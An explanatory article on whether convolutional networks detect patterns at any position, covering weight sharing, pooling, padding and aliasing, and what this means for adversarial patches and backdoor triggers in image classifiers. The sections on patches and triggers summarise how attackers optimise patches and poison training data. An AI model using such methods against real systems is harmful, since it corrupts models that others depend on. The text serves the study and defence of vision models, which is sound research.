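# Do deep networks detect patterns anywhere or only at fixed positions, and what does this mean for patch attacks and backdoor triggers?

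## What does it mean for a network to detect a pattern wherever it appears?

A convolutional neural network is a neural network for data laid out on a grid, most often the pixels of an image. It compares one small set of weights, called a filter, with every neighbourhood of the image in turn, an operation called convolution. The idea draws on work by the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who from 1959 onwards described cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys that respond to edges and bars only within one small region of the visual field, the cell's receptive field. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 repeated similar local detectors across the whole image, and Yann LeCun and collaborators later trained such networks from examples to recognise handwritten ZIP codes. The chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning traces this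 history.

A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, but it may still fail to recognise in one place a pattern that it recognises in another. Fukushima believed that the Neocognitron could recognise a pattern anywhere, and similar claims have persisted. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, collected several of these claims and attributed them partly to a confusion between equivariance and invariance. The difference matters in practice because some attacks on image recognition rely on a small pattern, such as a printed sticker, and the danger depends on whether the network responds to it everywhere or only in one corner of the frame.

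### Convolution and weight sharing

Take a row of eight pixels and a layer of eight units. In a dense layer every unit has its own weight for every pixel, 64 weights in all. Now demand that any shift of the input shift the output by the same amount. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* works out what this demand entails. Light a single pixel, and the units respond with some pattern of activity; light the next pixel instead, and they must respond with the same pattern one step along. The weight between a pixel and a unit can therefore depend only on the offset between them, which leaves 15 weights. If each unit also takes input only from the pixel at its own position and the two beside it, 3 weights remain, and every unit uses the same 3. This is weight sharing, and the layer has become a convolution:

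h(i) = u + Σₐ k(a) · x(i + a)

Here x is the input, k is the filter, u is a constant (the bias), and the offset a takes the values −1, 0 and 1. For an image, the formula only needs a second index. Mathematicians would call this operation a cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter first, but the difference doesn't matter here because training chooses the weights either way. Geometric Deep Learning's *Grids* proves that, on a grid without borders, a linear operation's output shifts with its input only if the operation is a convolution, so it must share weights across positions.

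The outputs h(1), h(2) and so on keep the layout of the input. Together they form a feature map, which records where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. A layer normally has many filters and so produces many feature maps. A nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, then acts on each cell separately and so preserves the layout. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so units in later layers depend on more of the image. With filters three pixels wide, a unit in the first layer has a receptive field of three pixels, and a unit in the second has one of five. Weiler's *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* explains that when a pattern moves from one unit's receptive field to another's, the second unit responds as the first did because the two share their weights.

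### Equivariance, invariance and pooling

Write T for a shift of the image by some fixed amount. The two properties are then:

f(T x) = T f(x)  (translation equivariance)

f(T x) = f(x)  (translation invariance)

Convolution is equivariant to translation but not invariant to it. When the input shifts, the feature map shifts too, so the map still contains the pattern's position. A classifier that has to output "dog" whether the dog is on the left or the right needs invariance, so some later step has to discard the position.

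Pooling is the usual candidate for making a network's output independent of where a pattern appears. A pooling layer summarises a group of cells by their maximum or average. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling*, a single response moves along a row of four cells that the layer pools in pairs. The output stays the same while the response moves within a pair, but changes when the response crosses into the next. Local pooling therefore tolerates some small shifts but is not invariant to shifts in general. Global pooling, which takes the maximum or average of the whole feature map, can handle larger shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018) show in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that if shifting the image only shifts the feature map, the sum of the map's values stays the same, because the map contains the same values in different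 places.

The proof is valid, but its premise often fails in real networks. Zero padding (a frame of zeros around the image) disturbs the feature map near the borders, and subsampling (keeping, say, every second cell) disturbs it nearly everywhere. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) points out that in an ordinary pooling layer, the subsampling causes the problem, not the pooling step itself.

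### An example with six cells

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much depends on what follows the feature map. The input is a row of six cells, each 0 or 1, and the pattern to detect is two adjacent ones. The filter is (1, 1), the bias is −1, and a ReLU follows. When the filter covers two ones, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. When it covers a single one, the result is 0, and when it covers none, the result is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The filter fits in five positions, so the feature map has five cells.

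| Input | Feature map | Maximum | Average | Dense layer with weights (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

When the pair moves two cells to the right, the response moves with it, which is equivariance. The maximum and the average are the same in both rows, which is invariance. The dense layer responds to the pair only in the first row. The filter and global pooling together form an any-position detector, a function that responds to the pattern wherever it appears, while the same filter and this dense layer form a fixed-position detector, which responds to the pattern only at or near one place. Because the filter is the same in both, inspecting it is not enough to determine which detector the network contains.

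A dense layer doesn't have to behave like this. With weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), it would sum the feature map and give 1 for both inputs. The architecture allows either outcome, and training determines which one the network learns. Global pooling, by contrast, always ignores where in the feature map the pattern was detected. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) therefore attribute much of the position sensitivity of older networks such as VGG-16 to their final dense layers, and replace those layers with global average pooling.

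Some tasks require sensitivity to position. In an exercise from Dive into Deep Learning, an image has one digit in one of nine cells, and the task is to identify the cell. A network that averages its feature maps cannot do this, but one with a suitable final layer can do it from the same maps.

A network may respond to an object everywhere because its training included examples at every position. Or it may learn the object at one position and immediately recognise it at others, which Biscione and Bowers call online invariance. Good performance on images with objects scattered all over them is evidence only of the first. A pattern planted at a single position tests for online invariance.

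### Three tests that look alike

Researchers have tested whether position matters by shifting the whole image, moving an object within its scene, or moving a small pattern across an otherwise unchanged image. All three are called translation, and each changes something besides position.

Shifting the whole image raises the question of what happens at the edges. In a cyclic shift the column of pixels that drops off on one side reappears on the other, so nothing gets lost, but no camera behaves in this way. When a camera turns slightly, one strip of the scene leaves the frame and a new strip enters. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by cutting a 224-pixel square out of a 256-pixel image and then moving the square. Their measure, consistency, is the probability that the output stays the same, over random images I and random permitted shifts Δ:

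consistency = E[ f(I) = f(T(I, Δ)) ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. The kind of shift makes a real difference to the verdict. One network in their comparison was invariant to cyclic shifts by construction. Yet for about a tenth of the images, some realistic shift of one pixel changed which other picture of the same class its internal representation matched best. The class label changed for under 3 percent, so the verdict also depends on what one counts as the output.

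Other ways of treating the edges have their own side effects. Azulay and Weiss shrank each picture, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. This keeps the whole picture in the frame, but the black surround is unlike most photographs. Three networks from 2018 or earlier changed their top answer in 18 to 20 percent of these cases, compared with 6 to 7 percent when a cropped square moved by one pixel. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues instead tile the image into a mosaic and cut the shifted picture out of that, which avoids black borders but repeats part of the scene.

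Moving an object within its scene changes what surrounds it, so a boat moved fifty pixels may end up on the quay. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) moved objects in photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and used another neural network to fill the holes they left. It tested five object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object and name it. On a scale where 1 means no loss of accuracy, moved objects scored 0.94 on average and rotated objects 0.57. Position, together with the change in context, was therefore a minor factor for these detectors. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) found earlier detectors less stable. When objects were pasted into other scenes, slight changes of position could alter the label of the pasted object and even the labels of other objects in the image. Showing objects on an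 empty canvas removes context altogether. Biscione and Bowers did this with items 50 pixels wide on a black square 224 pixels wide. Position is then nearly the only thing that varies, but the images no longer resemble those most networks have to process.

The remaining test keeps the scene fixed and moves a small pattern across it. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, using a grid of 112 by 112 positions, every second pixel of the image in each direction. Moving the pattern also changes what it covers. A square over a dog's head removes evidence for "dog" whatever is printed on it, while the same square over the lawn removes very little. Where the pattern succeeds therefore depends partly on where the object is. Separating the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the object would require a plain square of the same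 size at the same positions as a control.

A result from one test therefore does not carry over to another. For example, a network may keep its answer when the whole photograph shifts by a pixel, but respond to a small square only when it is in one particular corner.

### Patches and triggers

Sliding a small pattern over an image is the test that matters most for attacks, and there are two kinds of pattern to consider.

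An adversarial patch is a small image region that an attacker optimises to make an already trained network err. The network's weights stay as they are. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a sticker which, lying on a table beside a banana, made a classifier report a toaster. They chose the patch p to maximise

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the class the attacker wants and A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. The average runs over many images, locations and transformations. Position thus enters into the making of the patch: this procedure rewards a patch for working at many locations, while an attacker who used a single value of l would be rewarding it for working at one.

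A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker ties to a chosen output by tampering with training. In the usual procedure, described by Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, the attacker stamps a pattern, which can be as simple as a small grey square, on some of the training images and gives them the label of the attacker's choice. A network trained on these and clean images classifies ordinary pictures normally, but gives the chosen label when the pattern is present. A patch attack instead leaves the network unchanged and adapts the pattern to it. Whether a patch works at a new position depends on how the attacker optimised it and on what the network already responds to. For a trigger, it depends on what the network learned from the stamped examples, in particular whether it learned to detect the square anywhere or only where it was stamped, such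 as the bottom right corner.

The usual measure for both attacks is the attack success rate, but its definition varies. For Li and colleagues it is

ASR = Pr[ C(S(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

the probability that the network C assigns the target label to a stamped image S(x) whose true label y is a different one. The condition matters, because images that belong to the target class anyway would count as successes without any attack. Kimhi and colleagues count something easier: among images that the network classifies correctly without the patch, the share whose label changes to anything else. Under their definition an attack can score by hiding the object, which under the definition of Li and colleagues would seldom help. Rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

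An attacker who edits image files can put the pattern on the same pixels every time, but the position of a printed square stuck on a van depends on where the van stops, how far away the camera is and which way it points. Li and colleagues note that varying distance and angle change both the location and the appearance of a trigger. For this reason, *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) makes independence of location one of its requirements for a practical attack on object detectors. If the network has learned a fixed-position detector, the sticker works only in frames where it happens to land in the right spot, whereas with an any-position detector its location hardly matters.

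Studies of this question therefore keep two positions apart: the training position, where the trigger or patch sat when the attacker made the attack, and the test position, where it sits when someone tries the attack out. To put a number on how far an attack carries, Liu and colleagues measure the success rate at n test positions and take the mean:

(ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASRₙ) / n

They call this the trigger radiating effect, or more plainly, the position-averaged success rate. In one of their experiments, n was 144, with positions 50 pixels apart in a 12 by 12 grid on images 640 pixels wide. The figure depends on the grid, since closely spaced positions around the training position will give a higher mean than positions spread over the whole image. The mean also doesn't show how success varies with position. A mean of 50 percent could come from an attack that works half the time everywhere,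 or from one that always works in the left half of the image and never in the right.

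## Why can a convolutional network tell where a pattern is?

A filter that is identical at every position cannot by itself distinguish one place from another. Trained convolutional networks can still locate an object, sometimes without error. Dense final layers and zero padding let them use absolute position, and subsampling makes their responses depend on how a pattern lines up with the sampling grid. The channels of the last feature map can also carry position through global average pooling.

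### Dense layers after the last feature map

A dense layer can give a response great weight in one place and none in another, as in the six-cell example. AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest on the ImageNet photograph collection, ended in dense layers, as did the later VGG networks. Later designs, including the widely used ResNets, replaced these layers with global average pooling, as Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) describe in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. In theory, this made the whole network insensitive to position.

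To find out how much the dense layers matter, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues kept the convolutional part of VGG-16 and replaced the layers after it. They tested each version on photographs from 160 ImageNet classes, shifted by up to 50 pixels in each direction. With dense layers, accuracy was on average 9 percentage points lower at shifted positions than at the centre. The drop was 6 points with global average pooling and one small classification layer, and 5 points with pooled summaries from several depths of the network. The version with the single pooling layer was slightly more accurate than the one with dense layers, though it had only 82,000 trainable weights instead of 5.2 million. A fourth version added the pooled summaries but left the dense layers connected to the full feature map, and its accuracy again dropped by 9 points. Adding position-free information apparently helps a classifier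 little if it can still use information about position.

The 5 or 6 points that remain must have other causes. Shifting a photograph changes its content somewhat, but the convolutional layers also contribute.

### Zero padding

When a filter three cells wide sits on the first cell of a row, its left weight has nothing to multiply. Most networks supply a zero there. The following rows show what happens when two layers in succession apply the filter (1, 1, 1) to five ones:

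| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 1 1 1 1 1 |
| After one layer | 2 3 3 3 2 |
| After two layers | 5 8 9 8 5 |

The input of five ones is the same everywhere, but after one layer the end cells differ from the rest, and after two layers each value corresponds to a different distance from the nearest end. Each further layer spreads the border's influence one cell further inward. After subsampling, one cell covers several pixels, so the influence spreads in larger steps. An asymmetric filter can also make the two ends differ from each other. For example, (1, 1, 0) turns the five ones into 1 2 2 2 2, so only the left end differs from the rest.

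Kayhan and van Gemert point out that a filter can also push a pattern off the edge of the map. The filter (0, 0, 1) copies the right-hand neighbour of each cell, which moves everything one cell to the left. The input 0 0 0 0 1 becomes 0 0 0 1 0, but 1 0 0 0 0 becomes 0 0 0 0 0 because the 1 moves past the left edge. The same filter followed by global max pooling therefore gives 1 for a pattern at the right end and 0 for the same pattern at the left end.

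Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a convolutional network can classify images by location alone. They placed the same patch in the top left or bottom right corner of an image, and the network had to classify which corner it was in. A network with one convolutional layer, a single 5×5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling made no errors. It would have done no better than chance if convolution followed by global pooling were invariant to translation.

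Kayhan and van Gemert then measured how far from the border this works. They shrank ImageNet photographs to 56 pixels, put each one in two opposite corners of a black square 112 pixels wide, and surrounded the square with a black margin of up to 512 pixels. ResNet-18 could still tell the corners apart with a margin of 128 pixels. In a standard input of 224 pixels, no point is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the border can affect the network's response everywhere. BagNet-33, whose units have receptive fields only 33 pixels wide, failed far from the border. When they froze the convolutional weights, random weights worked only fairly close to the border, while weights from ordinary ImageNet training worked further in. Learning to classify photographs therefore also produces filters that carry information about position inward from the border.

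Islam, Jia and Bruce measured this position information in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020). They froze two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, took feature maps from five depths, and trained one small added convolution to turn them into a fixed picture, such as a ramp that brightens from left to right. The target was the same for every photograph, so the added layer could succeed only if the feature maps contained position. They scored the output with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the output ranks all pixels in the right order and about 0 if it is unrelated to the target. VGG-16 scored 0.74 and ResNet-152 scored 0.93, whereas the added layer working directly on the photographs scored 0.01. On a completely white image, which contains no clue to position, the networks scored 0.87 and 0.99. In VGG-16 the score rose steadily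 from 0.10 at the first depth to 0.66 at the last, as one would expect if the information enters at the border and spreads with each layer.

Without zero padding, the score of VGG-16 fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Murase, Suganuma and Okatani (2020), in *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?*, object to comparisons of this kind because each unpadded layer trims the map. The last feature map of VGG-16 shrinks from 7 by 7 cells to a single cell, which alone could cause much of the loss in performance. Their objection concerned accuracy at recognising objects, but it also applies to reading position. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, partly answer it by comparing kinds of padding that all preserve the size of the map. They trained a small network from scratch with each kind. The score for the left-to-right ramp was 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with circular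 padding (values from the opposite edge), and 0.21 to 0.22 with copies or reflections of the values near the edge. Zero padding therefore gave the network the most information about position, but the other kinds didn't remove it completely.

### When location replaces the pattern

A network may not use position even when it can detect it. Murase and colleagues trained a network to outline lungs and hearts in chest X-rays, where position should help because organs lie in similar places. Adding two input channels with the exact coordinates of every pixel changed the quality of the outlines by less than one percentage point on clean images. A much smaller, four-layer network did use the coordinates, which raised its score from a little over 0.5 to about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect outline. They conclude that networks do not use position when the pixels alone are enough.

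The opposite can also happen. Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. This rule works at any height in the image, but in training all examples of one class were near the top and all examples of the other were near the bottom. They then tested the networks with the heights swapped. The table gives the accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

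| Treatment of the border | Heights as in training | Heights exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Circular padding | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Full padding | 89.7 | 89.7 |

With no padding or ordinary zero padding, the networks learned the location and almost nothing about the colours. Leaving out the padding did not prevent this, because the filter then covers the outermost cells from fewer positions than the inner ones. Full padding uses a wider frame of zeros, so that every weight of the filter passes over every cell of the image. Full padding and circular padding each gave identical results in both tests, but circular padding joins opposite edges of the image, which creates content that was not in the original.

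The result resembles a backdoor that works only where the attacker planted it. But height alone predicted the class in the block task, while a trigger's location alone predicts nothing, since every clean image also has a bottom right corner. From images with a trigger always in that corner, a network could learn to respond to the pattern only when it appears there. Zero padding makes this possible even in a network without dense layers.

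Full padding guarantees that a pattern on a black background, as in the block task, is treated the same wherever it is, but it doesn't hide the edge of an ordinary photograph. With the filter (1, 1, 1), a single one on an empty row gives 1 1 1 wherever it stands, so the sum is always 3. A row of five ones gives 1 2 3 3 3 2 1, in which the edges are visible. Equal treatment is therefore compatible with what Islam, Jia and Bruce found when they added padding to their small readout layer. Position was easier to read with a frame two zeros wide, which Islam and colleagues identify with full padding, than with a frame one zero wide.

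### Subsampling and the sampling theorem

The effect of padding starts at the border, but subsampling affects patterns anywhere in the image. Suppose a filter responds sharply to a pattern and produces the feature map 0 0 1 0 0 0. Keeping every second value, starting with the first, leaves 0 1 0. If the pattern moves one cell to the right, the map becomes 0 0 0 1 0 0, and subsampling leaves 0 0 0. Global pooling cannot recover the lost response. If the pattern moves two cells instead, subsampling keeps the response.

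The network is therefore exactly invariant only to shifts by a multiple of its subsampling factor. VGG-16 reduces 224 pixels to 7 cells in each direction, a factor of 32, so it is exactly invariant to only one in 1,024 two-dimensional shifts. For the deeper InceptionResNetV2, Azulay and Weiss put the factor at 60 and the proportion at one in 3,600.

A smoother response fares better. If the filter's response is 1 2 1 instead of a single spike, the kept values are either the 2 alone or the two ones, and they add up to 2 in both cases. Azulay and Weiss make this general. Let r(x) be the response at position x and let xᵢ be the positions that subsampling keeps. They call the response shiftable if a fixed interpolation rule B can reconstruct all of it from the kept values:

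r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ)

Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

Σₓ r(x) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ), with K = Σₓ B(x − xᵢ)

where K is the same for every kept position. The left side is the sum over the complete map, which a shift of the image leaves unchanged. The sum over the kept values must then stay unchanged as well, and that sum is what global average pooling computes, up to a constant. The sampling theorem of Shannon and Nyquist states when such a reconstruction is possible: the grid must take at least two samples for each cycle of the fastest oscillation in the map. If it takes fewer, fast variation shows up as slow variation that was never there, a distortion called aliasing.

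Ordinary networks do not meet this condition, and Azulay and Weiss consider this a cause of the changed answers after one-pixel shifts. With pictures on a black background, the answer changed in as many as 29 percent of cases for one version of ResNet-50. To find where the instability arises, they trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the answer in fewer than 5 percent of cases for early layers, and more often for deeper layers, which come after more rounds of subsampling and nonlinear functions.

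More recently, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured the grid directly. They put global average pooling after pooling layers of different sizes and moved handwritten digits across the image. Accuracy rose and fell with the shift, peaking at multiples of the pooling size. The same effect left regular bands of lower accuracy in their modified VGG-16, with a drop of about 4 percentage points at most on handwritten digits at 128 pixels.

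### Why data augmentation does not cure it

Networks usually train on randomly chosen crops, so a photograph and the same photograph moved by one pixel are equally likely to appear in training. Azulay and Weiss argue that this data augmentation need not teach the network suitably smooth responses, because the network can reach zero training error by becoming invariant only for images like those in the training set. ImageNet is a narrow sample. Nearly all its pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the face in the centre.

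To test the explanation, they scored each test photograph by its similarity to the ten most similar training photographs. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical images, but it did so nearly 30 percent of the time for the least typical, even though the images were cropped the same way as in training. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, after shrinking the pictures and placing them at random positions on a black background. This augmentation helped mainly with pictures presented in the same way.

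*Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) adds a structural reason why some filters cannot learn to smooth a feature map before subsampling it. Smoothing requires a filter to combine neighbouring cells, but some of the shortcut connections in ResNets, which carry a feature map past several layers, subsample with a filter one cell wide. Such a filter scales slow and fast variation alike, so it cannot learn to blur, regardless of the training data. Earlier layers could in principle smooth the map in advance, but this would discard detail that the network may need elsewhere.

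### Position in the order of the channels

Global average pooling removes the layout of each feature map, but the list of averages, one per channel, can still encode position. If border information lets one filter respond only on the left and another only on the right, comparing their averages shows which side the object is on. The channels store position information that entered the network another way, mainly through the border.

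Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* by placing a small photograph in one cell of a larger black grid. Their network had one final channel per cell, and the channel with the largest value after global average pooling was its prediction of the photograph's location. These predictions were 100 percent accurate on grids of up to 7 by 7 cells. Padding with reflected or copied edge values instead of zeros did not change this result.

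In a variant, they randomly shuffled the pooled channels before the last classification layer. Location accuracy fell to 79 percent for 9 cells, 38 percent for 25 and 21 percent for 49. Object accuracy fell much less, from about 82 percent to between 70 and 74 percent. They infer that position depends on the order of the channels and that object identity largely doesn't. This contrast is less clear than it looks, because there were only ten kinds of object, compared with 25 or 49 locations on the larger grids. With nine locations, the shuffled network named the location correctly slightly more often than the object. The experiment still shows that position can survive global average pooling, which is what matters for triggers.

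They also looked for such channels in a network trained for a practical task, labelling every pixel in street scenes. They ranked the channels by how much their pooled values differed between each image and its mirror image. Switching off the 500 highest-ranked of 2,048 channels reduced the quality score from 74.0 to 64.7, while switching off 500 random channels reduced it to 70.5. A mirror image also reverses the shapes in the picture, so they repeated the ranking with mirrored filters and found a similar pattern.

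To target one region, Islam and colleagues used scenes with pedestrians only on the left and picked out the channels that were more active for these scenes than for their mirror images. Switching off ten of these "left" channels lowered the score in the left half of the image by 0.6 points, compared with 0.08 for ten "right" channels. The gap widened as they switched off more. The left channels therefore mattered more to the left half, but the test doesn't show whether removing them also harmed the right half, because the published curves cover only the left. Switching off channels also requires access to the network's internals, which an attacker with only a printed sticker doesn't have.

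### One pixel or the whole image

Subsampling and the other mechanisms work on different scales. Subsampling distinguishes positions by how they line up with the sampling grid, and in VGG-16 the same alignment recurs every 32 pixels. It may weaken the response to a trigger that moves by one pixel, but it cannot by itself make a trigger work in the bottom right corner and fail in the top left, because both corners contain every possible alignment. If subsampling were the only mechanism, a map of the trigger's success at each position would show a fine pattern repeating across the image.

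Dense layers and zero padding can let a network distinguish one corner of an image from another, and channels can carry that information to the classifier. If a trigger works only near its training position, these are the mechanisms to check. Consistency under small shifts mainly tests the effects of subsampling, so a good score is weak evidence that a trigger will work far from its training position.

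The difference also affects how to test an attack. Positions 50 pixels apart, as in the detector experiment by Liu and colleagues, differ both in their alignment with a 32-pixel grid and in their place in the image, so a failure at a single position could come from either alignment or place. Testing a few neighbouring pixels around each position would separate the two, since only an effect of alignment would change over so short a distance.

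### Remedies for subsampling

The simplest remedy is not to subsample. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10, and it was about as accurate as its counterpart with subsampling, at roughly 80 percent. Its answers did not change when they moved small pictures around on a black background, even when the pictures were of sizes absent from training. For large images, this approach takes too much computation.

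Blurring before subsampling takes less computation. In Zhang's 2019 design, the network computes max-pooling at every position, then applies a fixed blur before discarding any values. In a purely linear system, enough blurring would guarantee invariance to all shifts, but nonlinear functions break this guarantee. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a single spike at either of two neighbouring positions. After a blur with weights 1 4 6 4 1, subsampling leaves 0 4 4 0 in one case and 1 6 1 0 in the other. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next unit passes on only values above 5, it passes on nothing from the first row and the 6 from the second. In their tests with small images on a black background, networks with blurring still changed their top answer after about 15 percent of one-pixel shifts.

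Where the network blurs also matters. Zhang's design blurs after the nonlinear function that follows a subsampling layer. Vasconcelos and colleagues instead blur at the subsampling step, and only in paths that cannot learn to blur. They report better accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted photographs, with fewer and smaller blur filters, but their method does not guarantee invariance.

Another approach is to choose the grid based on the content. Keeping every second row and column of a feature map leaves one of four possible grids. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) describes a method, introduced by Chaman and Dokmanic in 2021, that compares the four grids by a criterion such as total energy and keeps only the highest-ranking one. In the example with the single spike, the method keeps the grid that contains the 1 both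 before and after the move, so the response is preserved. According to *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), this gives perfect consistency for cyclic shifts by whole pixels, while anti-aliasing methods also address shifts by a fraction of a pixel. An object in front of a camera seldom moves by exactly one pixel, and the realistic shifts of Shifman and Weiss showed the limits of a guarantee that covers only cyclic shifts.

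A method from 2026 removes the dependence on a grid altogether. Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, find the largest value in the feature map, describe the map by a set of smooth functions centred on that value, and rebuild a smaller map from the description. When the image shifts, the largest value and the functions shift with it, and the smaller map remains the same. They prove this for cyclic shifts by whole pixels, provided that the map has a single largest value. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they report the following figures, with consistency and accuracy in percent and the time for the pooling step alone:

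| Method | Consistency | Accuracy | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 90.9 | 92.0 | 1 |
| Blurring | 98.1 | 94.3 | 1.5 |
| Grid chosen by content | 100.0 | 94.5 | 9.5 |
| Centring on the largest value | 100.0 | 95.5 | 10 |

Invariance thus took more time but did not reduce accuracy. However, the images are only 32 pixels wide, and the method requires especially heavy computation for large feature maps.

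Alias-free designs are meant to handle fractional shifts as well. They have to control every operation that can create high frequencies, including the nonlinear functions. A ReLU puts a sharp corner into the signal, which adds arbitrarily high frequencies. Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so a network can use polynomials instead of the ReLU and filter out the limited excess. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) extends the analysis to normalization layers, which rescale feature maps. A layer that is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts is equivariant to all translations if and only if it doesn't alias. Researchers have since applied the alias-free approach to vision transformers.

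### Remedies for padding and channels

Unlike full padding, none of these methods addresses the border. Kayhan and van Gemert tested full padding and blurring, separately and together, on ResNets trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with images shifted diagonally by up to 64 pixels. For ResNet-34, consistency was 87.6 percent with neither, 89.2 with blurring, 90.1 with full padding and 91.5 with both. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, which fits the view that the two methods address separate causes. For ResNet-101, the deepest network, the combined gain was only about two points. Full padding made ResNet-50 about 15 percent slower to train.

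*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* proposes a training method that aims to make the pooled channels depend less on position. The network receives two crops of the same image, and the training objective penalises any difference between the two lists of pooled channels. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, consistency under shifts of up to 8 pixels rose from 70.1 to 85.6 percent with no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet it rose only from 89.5 to 90.2 percent, slightly less than with blurring. The method does not guarantee consistency, since it only encourages similar channels for the images and shifts that occur in training.

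### Whole images and moving patterns

All the proofs above concern a shift of the entire image, whereas a trigger moves across a scene that stays still. Azulay and Weiss also cover the case where one region of the image moves as a block. The pooled sum of a shiftable response then stays the same, as long as each receptive field involved lies wholly inside or wholly outside that region. This condition fails in the last layers of a deep network, where receptive fields are much larger than a small sticker.

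When a method adapts its grid to the content, the scene determines the grid if it supplies most of the energy in the feature map. A weak response to a moving trigger will then still fall sometimes on a kept cell and sometimes on a discarded one. If the method instead centres on the largest value, a trigger that produced that value would move the centre with it, and the next layer would receive the trigger's response in the same place wherever the trigger sat in the image. Singh and colleagues measured consistency only for shifts of whole images, so it is still unknown how often either case occurs with real triggers.

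## Does a network that learned an object in one place recognise it in another?

Because of dense layers and zero padding, a convolutional network may recognise an object in one place but not another. Whether this happens depends largely on training. The most direct test is to train a network on objects at a single position and then test it with the objects moved. Biscione and Bowers ran this test on seven networks. Most failed when they started from random weights, and all did better when they had first trained on ImageNet.

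### Objects learned at one position

Biscione and Bowers trained seven networks: AlexNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and four versions of VGG16. One VGG16 was plain, one had batch normalization, and two had batch normalization plus either blurring before subsampling or full padding. Each network learned ten classes of small items, all shown at the middle of the left edge of a black square, until it reached at least 95 percent accuracy. They did this with five collections: rendered 3D objects, clothes, Japanese characters, handwritten digits, and ten unfamiliar shapes with one image each. They then tested the networks on the same images all over the square, so errors could not come from unfamiliar examples.

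Starting from random weights, AlexNet and plain VGG16 did no better than guessing on any collection. In most networks, accuracy was high at the trained position but fell sharply after a short displacement. Batch normalization helped a little, as did blurring and full padding on some collections. Only DenseNet-121 recognised most of the collections across the square. Biscione and Bowers suggest that this may be because each of its layers has access to the earlier layers and the input.

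ResNet-50's failure is more surprising because the network ends in global average pooling. Its accuracy varied across the square in a checkerboard, the kind of pattern subsampling would produce. Plain VGG16 reached about 98 percent accuracy with the same pooling layer, and Biscione and Bowers could not explain the difference. One possible reason is that ResNet-50, unlike VGG16, has shortcuts that subsample without smoothing.

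Earlier studies had found failures at much shorter distances. *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation* (Blything, Biscione and colleagues, 2020) collects their results. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of networks without pretraining or global average pooling at the largest displacement in three of these studies.

| Images | Displacement | Trained at one exact position | Trained with small random shifts | Guessing |
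|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 pixels | 10 | 60 (shifts up to 10 pixels) | 10 |
| Handwritten digits | 18 pixels | 42 | 98 (up to 6 pixels) | 10 |
| Satellite radar images | 10 pixels | 50 | 80 (up to 8 pixels) | 20 |

The first row comes from *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), which concluded that data augmentation mattered more than architecture. That conclusion is too broad, because the comparison did not include global average pooling.

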